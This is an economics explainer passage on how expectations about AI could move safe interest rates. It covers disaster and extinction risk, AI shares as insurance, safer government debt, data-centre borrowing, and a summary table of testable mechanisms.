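Fear of a disaster that leaves people poor but alive lowers safe rates, because bonds still pay when people need the money most. Robert Barro's 2006 work on the rare disasters of the twentieth century is the usual reference for this effect, which Andrews and Farboodi distinguish from the effect of extinction.

Suppose that each year there is a probability q of a disaster that destroys a share b of everyone's consumption. A dollar is then worth (1 − b)^(−γ) times as much after the disaster as before it, and the safe interest rate changes by roughly

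−q × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1].

After extinction a dollar is worth nothing, so the term in brackets becomes −1 and the rate rises by q. The table shows the change in percentage points when q is 1%.

| Disaster with a 1% chance each year | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses a quarter of their consumption | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Everyone loses half of their consumption | −1.0 | −3.0 | −7.0 |
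| Extinction | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

With γ = 1, if investors think extinction and losing half of all consumption are equally likely, the effects of the two risks on the interest rate cancel out. Investors could then be very worried about AI without the rate changing. With γ = 2, a 1-in-300 chance of losing half of all consumption is enough to offset a 1% chance of extinction. Low yields are therefore weaker evidence that investors feel safe.

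The protection works only if the government can still pay. If consumption halves and the government repays half of its debt, the interest rate doesn't change when γ = 1, because lenders get half as many dollars but each is worth twice as much to them. If the government repays nothing, lenders demand the same extra interest as they would for extinction.

### AI shares as insurance

An AI boom could be a disaster for most investors if they don't share in the gains. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models a singularity that reduces investors' consumption. Much of the AI capital is privately held, so investors can't buy enough of it to protect themselves fully. The AI shares they can buy offer partial insurance, and they will pay extra for these shares.

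Suppose there is a 10% chance of a singularity that halves an investor's consumption. With γ = 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to her if that happens. The prices below ignore impatience and ordinary growth.

| Asset | Payment in ordinary times | Payment after a singularity | Average payment | Price she will pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | 1 | 3 | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| Other share | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
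| Safe bond | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

Without the fear of poverty, she would pay 1.20 for the AI share. Its value as insurance raises the price by three quarters, so its average return is lower than the bond's. High prices for AI shares could therefore reflect fear of AI as well as hope for profits. The bond is also worth more to her, and if it matures in ten years, its yield falls by 2.6 percentage points.

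If investors could buy stakes in all AI capital, they would share in the boom and need less insurance. Chen argues that government transfers could spread some of the gains that investors can't buy a stake in, and that the case for them becomes compelling once growth is fast enough to outweigh the economic cost of the taxes.

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote only the preface, and AI agents generated the rest of the paper by repeatedly revising and testing it. But the mechanism is ordinary asset-pricing theory, and Andrews and Farboodi treat it as a possible reason for bond and share prices to rise together. Their own data give it little support, because share prices mostly moved as usual around AI releases.

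### Safer government debt

The explanations so far assume that the government will certainly pay its debts in full. If investors doubt this, good news about AI could lower Treasury yields by making the debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that this happened around AI releases.

Investors can expect the government to repay them only if taxes will eventually exceed spending on everything except interest. Faster growth helps because it raises revenue much more than spending. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. As people's real incomes grow, they move into higher tax brackets, but the cost of Medicare depends mainly on the number of old people, and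 pensions already being paid rise with prices instead of wages.

The three economists calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. They estimate that Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors took this fully into account, although another passage gives 101 for the same case. The ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points in the three days around each of 17 AI releases. At 70 basis points per 0.1 points of growth, investors would need to expect only about 0.01 points of extra growth a year after each release to explain that fall. This is a much smaller change in beliefs than the simple Ramsey model requires, and it is in the direction one would expect from good news.

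But the estimate may be far too high. A Treasury bond pays a fixed sum however rich the government becomes, so good fiscal news can lower its yield only by removing compensation for risk. The calculation also assumes that the rate used to discount future surpluses rises with growth, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that Treasury yields would fall. Finally, the surpluses expected over the next thirty years are worth minus $12.5 trillion today, so all of the debt's value comes from surpluses the government is assumed to run after 2055.

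Congress could also spend the windfall. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for this effect in the market for credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. If AI news made US debt safer, insuring it should have become cheaper. Five-year Treasury yields fell, but the price of five-year insurance mostly moved as it did around random dates. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around the releases that brought AI forecasts forward. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened, but it didn't. They add that this gap is difficult to interpret because AI news may also change how risky companies are.

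The insurance evidence is less damaging than it looks. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig 2026) describes research on days when investors learned about future US deficits. Bad news raised yields because investors expected more inflation, wanted more compensation for holding long bonds, and would pay less for the safety and convenience of Treasuries. It had no systematic effect on the price of default insurance, so there is little reason to expect good fiscal news to move that price.

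Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, which lower expected inflation can't explain but lower compensation for holding long bonds could. The asset manager PIMCO, which itself invests in bonds, estimates that a drop in this compensation accounts for about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases. The estimate doesn't show that safer public finances caused the drop, since greater demand for safe assets would have a similar effect. The other half of the fall would have to come from lower expected short-term rates.

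### Paying for data centres

Borrowing to build data centres could raise interest rates whatever investors believe about extinction or abundance, and the sums are now large. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
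| Capital spending | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| As a share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

The shares are approximate because some of the spending takes place abroad. The spending grows by 1.8% of GDP between 2022 and 2026. If each one-point rise in the real interest rate makes households save an extra 1% of GDP and makes other businesses and homebuilders cut investment by 1% of GDP, the rate has to rise by 0.9 points to free up enough money. Paying for data centres out of profits doesn't avoid this, because the companies could otherwise have lent that money or returned it to shareholders.

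AI spending has had little effect on total investment so far. Horwich reports that US private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing investment has weakened while spending on AI has grown. McKay and Arellano think the AI boom is pushing interest rates up, but only moderately. Arellano adds that the technology sector produces about 15% of US output but accounts for only 7% of consumption. In the Ramsey rule, g is growth in consumption, so a boom in data centres raises interest rates less than a boom in consumption would.

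Total investment can stay flat even if AI is pushing up interest rates, because higher rates can shift money from housing to data centres. Weak housing investment could therefore result from the AI boom, but it could equally result from the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation, which also keeps mortgage rates high.

Through this mechanism, good news about AI should raise yields, the opposite of what Andrews and Farboodi found. But their method could easily miss this effect. Companies usually announce their spending plans with their quarterly results, so investors may learn little from a model release about how much the companies will borrow.

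The spending can also be evidence of what companies expect from AI. Wachter and Wachter reason that the five companies would risk bankruptcy if they spent this much without expecting profits to match. In their model, the best amount of capital for the AI sector is proportional to the sector's productivity, which has to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the investment projected for 2027. They then assume a 50% chance of a second jump of the same size in each of two years, and use share prices to estimate a chance of about 4% a year after 2030.

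The result is a total of 5 to 58 percentage points of additional GDP growth by 2030. Expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, far above the 2.5% that the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast for the late 2040s. The estimate depends on the companies' judgement, and executives may be too optimistic or may invest for fear of falling behind a rival. The 2027 figure is also the paper's own projection, since none of the five companies has issued formal guidance for that year.

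Even growth this fast raises the safe rate by only about half a percentage point in their model. They separate the two roles that γ usually plays, using 3 for aversion to risk and 1 for dislike of uneven consumption over time. With a value of 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 7% would raise the interest rate by five points under the simple Ramsey rule. Uncertainty removes nearly all of that increase, because nobody knows whether or when productivity will jump, and a safe bond is valuable in the years without a jump. The equity premium rises by about three points instead. Safe yields could therefore remain close to normal even while investors expect a large boom.

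### What else to look for

Several of these mechanisms may operate at once, with spending on data centres pushing rates up while anxious or wealthy savers push them down. A change in yields shows only the net effect, so identifying the causes requires other evidence.

| Mechanism | Safe interest rate | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone expects to share in faster growth | Up | Households save less and borrow against future income |
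| Fear of extinction | Up | Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds of the same maturity lose the same share of their value |
| Race to own AI capital | Up | Saving rises sharply, and bonds pay more than the return on productive capital |
| Workers who can buy only bonds fear for their wages | Down | Workers save more, and the equity premium widens |
| Gains go to rich people who save | Up during construction, down later | Short-term yields rise relative to long-term yields, and owners of capital save more |
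| Fear of a disaster that people survive | Down | Safe bonds gain value relative to most shares |
| AI boom that leaves most investors out | Down | AI shares rise together with safe bonds, while other shares lag behind |
| Growth makes government debt safer | Down | Treasury yields fall relative to yields on comparable corporate and foreign bonds |
| Spending on data centres | Up | Technology companies borrow more, and housing and other investment weaken |
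| Large but uncertain jumps in productivity | Slightly up | AI investment surges, and the equity premium widens |
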